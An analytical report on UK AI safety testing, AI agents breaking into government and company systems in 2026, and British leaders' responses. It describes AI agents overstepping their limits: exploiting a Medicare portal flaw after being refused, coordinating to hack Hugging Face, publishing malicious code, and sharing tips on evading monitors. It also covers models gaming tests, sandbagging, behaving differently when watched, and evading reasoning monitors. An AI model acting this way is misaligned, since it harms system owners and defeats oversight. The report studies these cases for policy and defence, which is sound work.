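OpenAI's own evaluations were more favourable, finding Astra less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. Both findings could be correct, because a model may break fewer rules across many ordinary situations and still do worse in one scenario that gives it a particular incentive to break them. Averages are therefore a better guide to everyday use than to rare failures. In a September update to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI cautioned that observing no failures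 does not establish that a model is reliable across settings.

Britain's AISI concluded only that GPT-6 Astra could possibly attempt such attacks outside a simulation. It named the model's awareness of being in a simulation as the test's main limitation. AISI had also turned off the classifiers, and OpenAI designed its standard safeguards to block this behaviour, so the result is not a forecast that the model will attack someone in three of every ten real tasks.

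### Models that recognise a test

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it otherwise would. Suppose a model breaks the rules in 20% of real tasks and of tests it doesn't recognise, but in only 2% of tests it does recognise. If it recognises half its tests, the testers will measure a rate of 11%. If its successor recognises all of them, the measured rate will fall to 2%, and the successor will look much safer even though it behaves the same in real tasks.

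A model can also behave worse when it thinks it is being tested, if it assumes the people in the scenario aren't real. Something like this may have happened in July. One agent's recorded reasoning about GitHub, the website that hosts the open-source project, includes the line "It seems more likely that we're actually in 2026 and GitHub is genuinely real", according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. Even so, the agent seems to have concluded that the developers it was targeting were part of the evaluation, though AISI calls the evidence on this point mixed.

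If the agent did believe the maintainer was part of an exercise, it seems less likely that it meant to deceive a real person. That is little reassurance about control, however, because the maintainer was real, and an agent that mistakes real people for part of an exercise can harm them without intending to.

Hiding the signs of a test from a capable agent is difficult. In April 2026, AISI placed OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in a sandbox on its research platform to see how much the agent could learn about its surroundings. Despite countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its operators was and pieced together a timeline of some of the institute's research.

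Capability tests are also vulnerable to sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly so that testers underrate it. Models can do this when told to. AISI searched more than 2,700 transcripts of its past tests for models sandbagging unprompted and found none, although in a few cases a model noticed it was being tested and acted differently. The search used an automated monitor to look for models that reasoned openly about underperforming, so it would have missed a model that kept such a plan out of its written reasoning.

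Better detection methods exist, but they may not keep up with larger models and harder tasks. AISI found that probes that look for signs of sandbagging in a model's internal activity worked well on small models. Monitors that read only the model's output and reasoning became less accurate as tasks got harder. Both methods lost accuracy when the institute tried them on a larger model doing a more complex task. One likely reason is that honest and deliberate mistakes can look alike, and models make more honest mistakes on hard tasks. OpenAI has since found that Astra models could evade its monitors of their written reasoning when testers instructed them to.

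Cheating can raise a model's score above its actual skill level, while sandbagging lowers it. In July 2026 AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Testers who look only at a score can't be sure whether it is too high or too low, so they also have to read transcripts, though human attention limits how thoroughly they can do this.

### Other institutes and their partnerships with Britain

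In 2025 the British institute's American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found two new security flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks on a computer for its user. By combining them with a technique for hijacking AI agents, CAISI could take over the agent's session in about half of its attempts, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). Such an attack is misuse, but it shows that a user can lose control of an agent to a stranger even if the underlying model is well aligned.

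In July 2026 the two institutes published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download, and found that it trailed the leading closed American models on cyber skills.

Several countries' institutes jointly tested AI agents in 2025. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led the work on cybersecurity. Singapore's part covered two models and nine languages, and examined how safely the models behaved as agents and how well they judged the behaviour of other agents. The participants mainly wanted to learn how to run such tests, so the exercise offers little evidence about whether models would evade control. Comparable methods are still useful, because one government can rely on another's results only if it understands how they were produced. The institutes' international network met in Seoul in July 2026 to continue work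 on best practice.

Britain has also made agreements with individual countries. The table gives their contents as AISI summarises them.

| Partner | Date | Content |
|---|---|---|
| France (the research institute Inria) | February 2024 | Cooperation on AI safety research |
| United States | April 2024 | Joint tests, shared research, shared access to models, exchange of staff |
| Canada | By May 2024 | Partnership between the two institutes |
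| Australia | May 2026 | Best practice in evaluation, shared research findings |
| Germany | June 2026 | Joint statement on developing advanced AI safely and managing its risks |

In these summaries, only the American agreement includes access to models. Australia can learn from Britain how to run tests and what Britain's tests found, but that does not give it an unreleased model to examine. In April 2026 Liz Kendall, then Britain's technology secretary, said Britain would work on AI security with "middle powers" such as France, Germany and Canada, according to ARY News' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). She said many countries wanted to learn from AISI after its evaluation of Mythos.

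AISI is the best-funded government body of its kind, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. In May 2024, six months after AISI began testing, its technical team had more than 30 researchers. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, thinks it has more overall capacity than its American counterpart, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. But AISI relies on companies choosing to let it test unreleased models, whereas the European Union's AI Office has legal powers over developers.

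### Britain's access to unreleased models

OpenAI describes its agreements with the British and American institutes as voluntary. The agreements give testers far more access than ordinary customers get. AISI has acknowledged receiving non-public tools and details of safeguards from both OpenAI and Anthropic, and as a trusted partner it can switch off filters that customers can't. Without this cooperation, AISI could test models only after their release and with their safeguards in place, so it would learn less about what they can do.

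The arrangement worked well in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos but did not release it to the public. AISI was the only government organisation outside the United States with access for safety testing, and it published its findings six days after the announcement, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026).

The US Commerce Department then ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign access to two newer models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The British government, then under Keir Starmer, asked for an exemption and was told there was "zero chance", according to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*. The department lifted the restrictions at the end of June (Chatham House, *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals*, 2026). Less than a month later, AISI was running Mythos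 5 in the tests that went wrong.

On 1 September Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners without giving it to AISI. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reports that AISI's Henry de Zoete told the chair of a parliamentary committee that no organisation outside the United States had access to the model. He added that AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra before its public release. Later that month, the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from Britain until American officials had reviewed them. Politico first reported the request, and a British official confirmed it to Bloomberg.

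LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* attributes the UK's loss of access to Mythos 5.1 to this request. That may be right, but Business Standard reports that Anthropic gave AISI no explanation, and news of the request came about three weeks after the model's release.

In October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that AISI would again be able to test the most powerful models before release. He had lobbied for the change, according to the Telegraph, as reported in NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. When Bloomberg asked him how long the arrangement would last, he replied that a country relying on someone else's technology has "to be clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". Cooperation with OpenAI, at least, appears to have continued, since the Zero Energy results include a test of GPT-6.2 Astra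 with its safeguards disabled.

Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, argued after the Mythos 5.1 decision that an institute dependent on volunteered models "has no teeth", and that governments should make independent testing compulsory. A legal duty would help with a company that preferred not to cooperate. It would help less with an American order to withhold a model, because the company would have to break one country's law or keep the model off the British market. A British law that applied only to models on sale in Britain would also miss models that companies use only internally.

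Governments without privileged access can instead test models whose weights anyone can download. They need nobody's permission and can remove the safeguards themselves. In July 2026 AISI found that two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. An institute in any country could use such models to study what frontier models could do roughly half a year before. It would learn much less about how the newest closed models tend to behave, since even models from the same period can behave very differently, as Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did in July.

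## Cases in which AI agents acted beyond their instructions

In June 2026 an AI agent that OpenAI was training broke into an Australian government website while looking up a statistic. OpenAI had not asked it to do this. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) describes this as possibly the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website. In November an Australian minister gave parliament almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about the incident.

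### The Medicare portal

OpenAI had asked the agent to research how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in the Australian state of Victoria. It was supposed to use public statistics, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI’s AI accessed government files, and its disclosure email was weirdly cheerful*. The agent first tried to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a government statistics agency, and failed. It then turned to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, where researchers look up aggregate figures on Australia's universal health insurance. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the break-in happened between 4 and 5 a.m. on 19 June in eastern Australia, when it was still 18 June in the United States, the date most accounts give.

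When the portal blocked some of its requests, the agent got in by sending instructions through the public reporting page, which the server carried out without requiring an account or password. Security specialists call this kind of flaw remote code execution and rank it among the most serious, because an intruder can run commands on the machine instead of just reading its pages. The agent read parts of internal program files and settings and obtained a list of files. It also created a small test file on the server and read it back, which showed that it could write to the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had deleted data or set up continuing access.

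The statistics the agent reached were totals, not records of individual people. News' *OpenAI apologizes to Australia over unauthorized AI access to government websites* (2026) reports that the portal is separate from the systems that handle Medicare claims and personal information. Grattan's *When rogue AI agent 'scaled a fence', it reinforced Albanese's case* (2026) reports that Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, likened the agent's access to climbing a fence, whereas he said the government keeps personal data in a safe and national security information in a fortress.

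In its first email to the Australian government, OpenAI wrote that it had found no evidence that the agent had accessed credentials, meaning passwords or keys. In its public apology at the end of September, the company said that the agent had accessed credentials, A News reports. A stolen password can give access to other systems. On 24 September, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that the evidence available at the time showed no broader compromise of the network.

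### Fourteen weeks from break-in to disclosure

Neither OpenAI nor the Australian government noticed the break-in when it happened. OpenAI found it 54 days later, on 11 August, while reviewing billions of training and evaluation runs in response to the Hugging Face attack. It told Australia 30 days after that. In the interval, its chief executive, Sam Altman, met Marles in person, but they did not discuss the breach, according to Antena 3's *Culmea ironiei*, which relays reporting by Guardian Australia.

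On 10 September OpenAI emailed an address that Services Australia, the agency responsible for the portal, provides for the public to report security flaws. Staff check that inbox once a day. The agency's security team opened the email on a Friday afternoon, about 36 hours after it arrived, and confirmed the flaw the following Tuesday. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about the breach nine days after the email. Albanese made it public on 24 September, fourteen weeks after the break-in.

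Most of the criticism was about how long OpenAI took to tell Australia, and its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised for the delay at a parliamentary hearing on 6 October. But for more than half of the fourteen weeks, OpenAI did not know that anything had happened. A rule requiring it to report within 48 hours of discovery would have cut about four weeks but would not have shortened the first eight. Those could only have been shorter if OpenAI had monitored the agent during training or Services Australia had detected the intrusion itself.

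It is still unclear why the Australian government's own systems missed the Medicare breach. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) reports that in November the government accepted 18 recommendations from a rapid review but did not release the review's findings. The recommendations include considering mandatory reporting by AI companies, and Albanese has also announced a safety regulator, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that the Australian Federal Police have not opened a criminal investigation, because nobody formally reported a crime, so it is still not known whether anyone broke the law.

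### Other Australian sites

When Albanese announced the breach, officials believed it was the only one. Marles said the agent's dealings with three other government sites appeared "entirely normal" and had involved only public information, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. Four days later, OpenAI admitted in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) that its models had accessed Australian government websites "in ways they were not authorised to".

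Besides Services Australia and the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, the company named Victoria's health department and New South Wales's crime statistics bureau. In Victoria, agents found an exposed access key for a health reporting system and retrieved configuration details and aggregate survey results. In New South Wales, an agent accessed the crime bureau's public mapping tool, according to TechRadar. Infobae reports that the state's premier, Chris Minns, described the target as a research database. OpenAI said its models had not accessed individual crime or medical records.

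The company later added a fifth agency, the New South Wales parks authority. A model researching wildfires had sent specially constructed queries to the authority's fire-history service and used the replies to work out details of the database that the authority had not meant to expose. The intrusion was smaller than the one at Medicare, but the method was similar.

Australian officials learned of the wider pattern from OpenAI, whose agents were responsible, and had to correct their own account within days. The company has since become faster at telling them. The News' *OpenAI admits ‘not good enough’ response to Australia government hacks* reports that OpenAI told New South Wales about another intrusion within 48 hours, and credited new monitoring that raises an alarm when a model in training uses the internet without authorisation.

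### Hugging Face, Anthropic and Google

The attack that prompted OpenAI's review took place from 11 to 13 July 2026. During a test of their hacking skills, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code for other developers. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. Four days later, OpenAI concluded that its agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

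METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, published in August, found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. Only two models were involved, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust*, but a company can run many agents on the same model.

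METR found that the agents seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the test's scoring worked, rather than to steal the answers. The incident at Hugging Face was still more worrying than the Medicare breach in one respect, because the isolation between agents failed and hundreds of them could use what one discovered. Developers isolate agents partly to keep one agent's mistake from spreading to others.

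Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its own models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured security tests going back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). In one case, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, the main public library of Python code, and the package ran on 15 systems.

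Google's model Gemini entered the systems of three companies during a security test in May, according to *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії* on the Ukrainian site bzh.life. The Straits Times adds that Gemini got into systems by guessing login details.

Researchers outside the AI companies found that AI agents had made more than 15,000 edits to a German wiki that anyone can change, according to Fortune (2026). The agents used the pages to exchange tips on cheating, hacking and hiding their behaviour from human monitors. When the wiki's moderators began deleting pages in June, one agent posted a workaround on a backup page for the others. About half of the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI, but this is weak evidence of where the agents came from because anyone can choose such a name. Stronger evidence is that the activity stopped abruptly after people or organisations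 with links to known OpenAI addresses visited the site.

| Case | Setting | What the agents did | How it came to light | Time until public disclosure | Known harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare portal, June 2026 | Training of an internal OpenAI model | Ran commands on a government server and read non-public files | OpenAI's later review | 14 weeks | Exposure of aggregate statistics and internal files; cost of the response |
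| Hugging Face, July 2026 | OpenAI test of hacking skills | Coordinated with one another and broke into internal systems | Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion | 3 days from the end of the attack | Intrusion, with minimal economic damage according to Amodei |
| Three organisations, from April 2026 | Badly configured Anthropic tests | Gained unauthorised access; one model published malicious code | Anthropic's own discovery | Up to about 4 months | Three intrusions; malicious code ran on 15 systems |
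| Three companies, May 2026 | Security test of Google's Gemini | Guessed login details and entered real systems | Press reports | At most 5 months | Three intrusions |
| German wiki, by June 2026 | Public website | Exchanged advice on cheating and avoiding monitors | Outside researchers | About 3 months after moderators began deleting pages | Unwanted edits for moderators to remove |

Hugging Face disclosed the attack on it within days, but Australia learned of the Medicare breach only because OpenAI reviewed its own records. The attack on Hugging Face, a technology company, involved hundreds of agents and was much easier to notice than a single early-morning visit to a health agency's old statistics site. Governments are most likely to miss quiet intrusions like the Medicare breach.

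### How serious the Medicare breach was

The Medicare breach is a deviation, the lowest of the three degrees of loss of control on the scale that Stix and colleagues propose. The agent reached no personal records and left no continuing access, and Services Australia could contain the problem by fixing or replacing one server. The investigations and government review surely cost far less than the $1.4 billion at which the next degree begins.

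It is less clear that the breach was a loss of control. As far as anyone knows, the agent did not resist being stopped, and OpenAI could have ended the run at any moment if it had been watching. The case would not meet the International AI Safety Report's definition, which requires that people have no clear path to regaining control. It fits the European definition better, because that one includes losing the ability to reliably direct a model, and OpenAI's instructions did not keep the agent to public data. The breach was probably a brief failure to direct an agent, which OpenAI then took a long time to notice.

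The scale does not account for that second failure, because it measures how much harm an event does and how hard the harm is to interrupt, but not how long the event can go unnoticed. Suppose the same agent had found a way into a server that held patient records and had kept its access. Stopping it might have been just as easy technically, but it would have had 54 days to work before OpenAI looked. A government that classified incidents only by damage would rank the Medicare case lowest and might overlook the weakness that could make a similar case much worse.

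### Early sign or faulty test

OpenAI regards the Australian breaches as accidents. Kwon told the parliamentary hearing that they were "not super sophisticated", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). There is a good case for treating them as ordinary security failures. The Medicare portal was an outdated system with a flaw that a human hacker could also have used, and in Victoria someone had left an access key exposed. Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026) reports that the model was for internal use only and lacked the safeguards of OpenAI's public products. But OpenAI had let it reach live websites during training. Anthropic's intrusions also began with badly configured tests. If this explanation is right, incidents of this kind should become rare once governments repair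 their old servers and companies seal their test environments.

Maurice Chiodo of the University of Cambridge called the Medicare case a possible significant escalation from other recent incidents, bzh.life reports. Albanese stressed that the agent had looked for a way around the portal's clear refusal. Agents from three companies have now broken into outside systems, so the problem isn't limited to one developer's training methods.

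These two explanations can both be true. A flaw in the server explains how the agent got in, but not why it tried. Most people with the same research question would have reported that the figure was not available, or asked the agency for it. The most likely reason the agent did neither is that its training rewarded correct answers without penalising how it obtained them. This is a fairly mundane kind of misalignment, because the agent was still trying to answer the question it had been given. There is no sign that it was trying to escape, copy itself or gain power.

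The mundane explanation is somewhat reassuring about the agent's aims, but much less so about whether people can control such agents. A more capable agent with the same habit would find more ways around obstacles, and the harm to whoever owns those obstacles would be the same whatever the agent's motive.

The fact that the model was still in training also offers limited reassurance, because every new model goes through training, usually before its developer has added all the safeguards of the finished product. According to TechRadar, OpenAI's newer monitoring has already detected another model getting live internet access during a training run. People stopped that run, so the episode is evidence that restrictions can fail and that good monitoring can limit the consequences.

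GPT-6 Astra occasionally attacked out-of-scope targets in AISI's simulation even after the testers had clarified its instructions, so faulty set-ups can't explain all of the available evidence. However, the model may have detected that the targets were not real.

The two sides disagree mainly about whether the behaviour will fade as developers improve their tests or grow as models become more capable. The companies hold data that could help settle this. OpenAI is reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025. If it published the number of incidents and runs for each model, along with the restrictions in force, outsiders could see whether newer models break their restrictions more often under the same conditions, which they can't learn from a list of individual cases.

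In September it emerged that OpenAI's agents had also been active on the sites of the United States education and commerce departments and the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets. The Queenslander's *PM boosts calls for global AI response after US hack* (2026) describes these as hacks, but OpenAI said that the incident was not a breach but further evidence of the technology acting unpredictably. That is a significant admission about control, because a developer can't promise that its agents will stay out of a government website's private files if it can't predict what they will do there.

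### The attack on Britain's Department for Work and Pensions

The cyberattack on Britain's Department for Work and Pensions in November 2026 is superficially similar, since it involved AI and targeted a government body that pays benefits. Burnham told members of Parliament that payments were continuing and that there was no evidence that anyone had taken personal data, according to LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules*. He did not name a culprit.

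He cited the speed and nature of the activity as evidence of AI involvement. Speed may well show that software was making decisions faster than a person could, but it can't show whether a person had told the software to attack. A criminal gang using an AI agent and an agent that had gone beyond the limits of a company's test could look much the same to the department's security staff. In the Medicare case, OpenAI's records provided information the victim lacked: the agent's original task, the steps it took and the fact that nobody had told it to break in. Without those records, Australian investigators who found traces of the intrusion would probably have looked for a human attacker.

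Misuse remains the more likely explanation for the British attack, because people constantly attack government departments and many attackers now have AI tools. The case shouldn't count as evidence that agents escape human control unless investigators trace the activity to an agent and establish what its operator asked it to do.

Burnham also said that the National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. Some of the increase may come from victims getting better at recognising these attacks or becoming more willing to report them. As deliberate attacks increase, it also becomes harder to identify an occasional agent acting without orders.

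### How many cases go unseen

Case reports show that something can happen, but they are a poor guide to how often it does. To calculate a rate, outsiders would need to know the number of incidents and the number of opportunities for one. OpenAI has said its review covered billions of runs, which suggests that serious incidents are very rare per run. But if one run in 100 million led to a break-in, a company that carried out a billion runs a month would still cause ten a month.

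The number of incidents is uncertain too. Nobody can read billions of transcripts, so a company has to rely on automated searches, which miss some incidents. If a search found 20 incidents but missed 19% of the total, the same share of rule violations that GPT-6.2 Astra missed in AISI's test, the true number would be about 25.

Comparing two independent searches would give a better estimate. Suppose a company finds ten intrusions in its records, a government finds five in its own systems, and four of them are on both lists. The company has found four of the government's five, or 80%, which suggests that its ten cases are about 80% of a total of 12 or 13. The Australian government found nothing independently, so it has no second list to compare with OpenAI's and cannot check whether OpenAI missed any cases.

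Dave Orr, Anthropic's head of safeguards, told the same parliamentary hearing that a review of hundreds of millions of transcripts had found no similar breaches of Australian government sites, according to The News. Anthropic's agents may behave better, they may have had fewer tasks involving Australian data, or Anthropic's search may have been less thorough. Outsiders can't tell which, because neither company's review is open to them.

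Companies also choose what to disclose. The Standard reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledged to the Australian parliament that they could decide whether to tell the victim. A break-in at a national health service would be hard to keep quiet, but one at a small business might never become public. The public learned about the German wiki only because agents had left thousands of messages where anyone could read them.

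The cluster of cases in mid-2026 could make the problem look as if it was growing faster than it was. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI searched its old records and Anthropic went through its own transcripts, so several months of incidents became public within a few weeks. Some of the apparent increase came from companies looking for such incidents for the first time. Earlier incidents may have gone unrecorded, particularly any from before November 2025, when OpenAI's review begins.

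## What leaders in Britain, Canada and Australia have said

A speech by a prime minister or minister shows that they are paying attention to a subject and what they say they will do about it, but not whether their government could detect or stop an escaped AI agent. Some statements are also much stronger evidence of intent than others. If a leader names a sum of money, a date or a responsible minister, critics can check a year later whether anything happened, which they can't do with a promise to take all risks seriously.

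Leaders in Britain, Canada and Australia all spoke about AI risk in the second half of 2026, but often about different dangers. The danger a leader names shapes what the government is likely to do next. Governments worried about criminals with AI tools strengthen their cyber defences, while those worried about losing control of AI should ask whether developers can see what their systems are doing and stop them.

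### Britain from Bletchley to the House of Lords

At the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, Britain's technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, said loss of control over AI was the risk that concerned her most, according to The Independent's *‘Terminator-style’ loss of control is biggest AI risk, Technology Secretary says*. She ranked it first because of how bad the outcome would be, though she also called it "much more hypothetical in nature".

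The prime minister, Rishi Sunak, was more guarded. He said that people in the industry disagreed, nobody could be certain, and it was important not to be "alarmist". But he thought there was a case for believing that AI could pose a risk on the scale of pandemics and nuclear war, and that leaders therefore had a responsibility to act before the debate was over. He also said that companies could not "mark their own homework". The most lasting result of his position is Britain's AI institute, which began testing models that month.

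Several countries then gave the subject lower priority. BNN Bloomberg's *Why are we talking about an existential threat from AI?* (2026) dates the change to the start of the second Trump administration, when governments began to focus more on the economic benefits of AI. In its election manifesto, Britain's Labour Party had promised "binding regulation" of the companies that develop the most powerful models, but eighteen months later its government had published neither a draft law nor a consultation.

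A Liberal Democrat peer made that complaint in the House of Lords, Parliament's unelected upper chamber, on 26 January 2026. Westminster Brief reproduces the exchange, which began when a Labour peer urged the government to take superintelligence seriously and start talking to other countries about controls. The Labour peer quoted the head of MI5, the domestic security service, who had warned of "non-human, autonomous AI systems which may evade human oversight and control". MI5 doesn't sell AI products, which gives the warning some weight. However, its head was speaking of "potential future risks", not something MI5 had already seen.

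The minister replied that the government would "remain vigilant". She said that the AI Security Institute was tracking capabilities that would test the limits of human control, and called this one of the most pertinent questions about superintelligence. She also said that regulators should deal with the vast majority of AI "at the point of use", as they were already doing in areas such as data protection and medical devices.

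That approach makes sense for a medical device, because a regulator can examine the product that patients will use, but it helps much less with loss of control during development. The OpenAI agent that broke into Australia's Medicare portal five months later was still in training, so there was no point of use to regulate, and a medicines or data-protection regulator would have had no obvious reason to examine it.

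Another peer recalled that in 1982 the government asked the philosopher Mary Warnock to examine the ethics of human embryology, long before much of the science was possible. The peer wanted a similar commission on superintelligence, and worried that the AI Security Institute was studying what AI does rather than what it should do. The minister answered by describing the institute's research, which can help a government detect that control is weakening but doesn't settle how to respond.

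### How AI reached the top of Burnham's agenda

Andy Burnham had said little about AI when he became prime minister in July 2026. Shortly before Burnham took office, Manthorpe reported in *Andy Burnham’s AI Question* that Burnham's team did not see AI as a priority in itself. The team wanted to fit AI into existing plans for decentralisation and public services, and to reduce Britain's dependence on the United States, though it had not yet worked out how. Manthorpe wondered whether this approach would survive an "AI shock".

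Some British MPs and peers have pressed the government to act without waiting for a crisis. On 8 September the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill to prohibit artificial superintelligence. Three days later, more than 70 MPs and peers asked Burnham to support it and to use Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 to seek an international agreement, according to Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*. They included 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service. The signatories were only about 5% of the members of the two houses, but they came from several parties, including Labour, the Conservatives, the Liberal Democrats and the Scottish National Party. The government said the bill was not the right approach.

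Burnham did take up the G20 idea. Breese (2026) reports in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* that he promised at Labour's conference that autumn to put AI "centre stage" during Britain's presidency. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said at the same conference that Britain had already effectively banned superintelligence. He argued that the country lacked the energy and data centres to build it, and that copyright law made it illegal to develop a frontier language model there. He therefore saw no need to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill".

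Breese cites John Buyers, a partner at the law firm CMS, who told Tech Policy Press that Narayan was "overstating the position under English law". Training a model on unlicensed material can infringe copyright, but it is unlikely to be a crime, and the material's owners usually have to sue to enforce their rights. A developer that bought licences or used its own material could train lawfully.

A real ban would not have addressed the main worry either, because it would have covered only AI built in Britain. The agents that broke into government websites belonged to an American company, and they could reach a British server as easily as an Australian one. Narayan gave a reason why superintelligence is unlikely to come from Britain, but superintelligence built elsewhere could still harm Britain.

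### Burnham's evidence on 30 November

Burnham went much further before the Liaison Committee, where the chairs of parliamentary committees question the prime minister. Liam Byrne, an MP whose committee had published a report on AI safety two weeks earlier, asked him about attackers with AI tools and about AI systems that advance faster than people can make them safe. Byrne published the exchange that evening in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026).

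Burnham read out passages from the AI Security Institute's letter and said that humans "have to remain in control of this technology". He proposed four principles for the Manchester Compact, the agreement he hopes to reach with the other G20 countries:

- **Control.** AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and intervene.
- **Transparency.** Developers share what they know about the risks and report incidents quickly.
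- **Verification.** Independent experts check how developers manage the risks, possibly from inside the companies.
- **AI for good.** Developers build AI for public benefit and keep it out of the hands of bad actors.

The control principle comes close to defining what it means to keep control, which Narayan had not done when an MP asked him for a definition in March. It also sets a demanding standard, which OpenAI would not have met in the Medicare case because the company didn't know for 54 days that anything had gone wrong.

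Burnham was less precise about how near the danger is. In 10 Downing Street's account, the world is approaching a tipping point at which AI can improve itself without human direction. LBC reported that Burnham also told the committee "we're at the tipping point" where AI could start to cause significant harm. These claims differ because AI could cause significant harm, such as a wave of fraud, without coming any closer to improving itself without human direction.

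Burnham also said that the prospect of recursive self-improvement had "come a lot closer in recent months". The Straits Times attributes this remark to the institute's letter, but Byrne's transcript shows it as Burnham's own comment between two quotations. The passages he read out were more cautious and said it was "highly uncertain" how far the process would go.

Burnham's statistic about a sharp rise in AI-assisted cyberattacks in November doesn't support the claim about control either. He reasonably cited it to show that "something is changing", but a country could suffer many more such attacks even if every AI system involved did what its operator wanted.

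The institute made the better argument for speaking out before the evidence was conclusive. It warned in its letter that clear evidence of a sharp acceleration "may only become available once it is already under way", according to Self (2026), in *Burnham*. If so, a prime minister who waits for proof will probably speak too late to influence what happens.

### The AI Cabinet Committee and the money

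Burnham announced a new AI Cabinet Committee, which he will chair. British cabinet committees are groups of ministers who settle policy for the whole government. The committee is a more substantial commitment than a speech because it can make departments agree. For example, the technology ministry and the security departments could use it to adopt one definition of loss of control and decide which of them would lead in an emergency.

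Downing Street's announcement does not say that the committee will address the risk of losing control over AI. The committee's task is to unlock the opportunities of AI "while managing it safely", and the announcement does not name the other members or a first decision. With that remit, the committee could easily spend most of its time on data centres and productivity.

The government also cited £500 million from the Budget, on top of £200 million from the last Spending Review. The new money is for testing frontier AI, AI-powered cyber defences, and protecting schools, hospitals and councils. Only the testing relates directly to loss of control, and the announcement does not specify how much of the money is for testing. Britain spends far more on testing than the United States. The Associated Press puts the American institute's budget at about $10 million a year, an eighth of its British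 counterpart's, which implies about $80 million for Britain's AI Security Institute.

Most of Burnham's other domestic measures concern cyberattacks. He ordered an investigation into the attack on the Department for Work and Pensions, a rapid review of every department's cyber defences, and a national cyber plan due on 9 December. He used his strongest words about loss of control, but there he mainly offered work with other countries and companies: principles to negotiate, technical standards from the AI Security Institute before the G20 meeting in Miami, and the institute's help with evaluations. This division is understandable, since Britain can repair its own servers but can't direct how an American company trains its models.

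### What prompted the change, and the replies

According to LBC, Burnham told MPs that he "had to be persuaded to appoint an AI minister in the Cabinet" and was now "extremely relieved" that he had. He attributed his change of mind to conversations with AI companies, including Anthropic, and to the institute's letter, which had arrived the day before. He said that even people in the companies were becoming worried that AI was accelerating without guardrails.

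Press commentators put more emphasis on the attack on the Department for Work and Pensions. The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* quotes Tom Ough of UnHerd, who thought it had taken both the attack and the letter to get Burnham "truly exercised". Ough gave him some credit for changing his mind but wrote that "it reflects poorly on him that it has taken this long". Andrew McDonald of Politico thought Downing Street felt it needed to show it had a grip on the issue. If the attack was decisive, the shift may be fragile. Investigators could find that an ordinary criminal gang was behind it, and the urgency might then fade.

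Byrne welcomed the four principles, which he said echoed his committee's report, but asked whether the companies would accept them. He pointed out that Anthropic had recently redacted much of the evidence in an outside evaluator's report. Burnham answered that companies had told him intervention was needed. That doesn't settle Byrne's question, because a company can sincerely want governments to intervene and still withhold the data outsiders need to check its work.

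The industry's public response was broadly favourable, which is unsurprising after those conversations. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* notes that Dario Amodei's essay of the same day also called for independent evaluators and for measures to manage the pace of development. Burnham's idea of placing experts inside the companies resembles one Amodei proposed in September. A government that adopts proposals from the companies it wants to restrain should ask what they have left out, even if the proposals are good.

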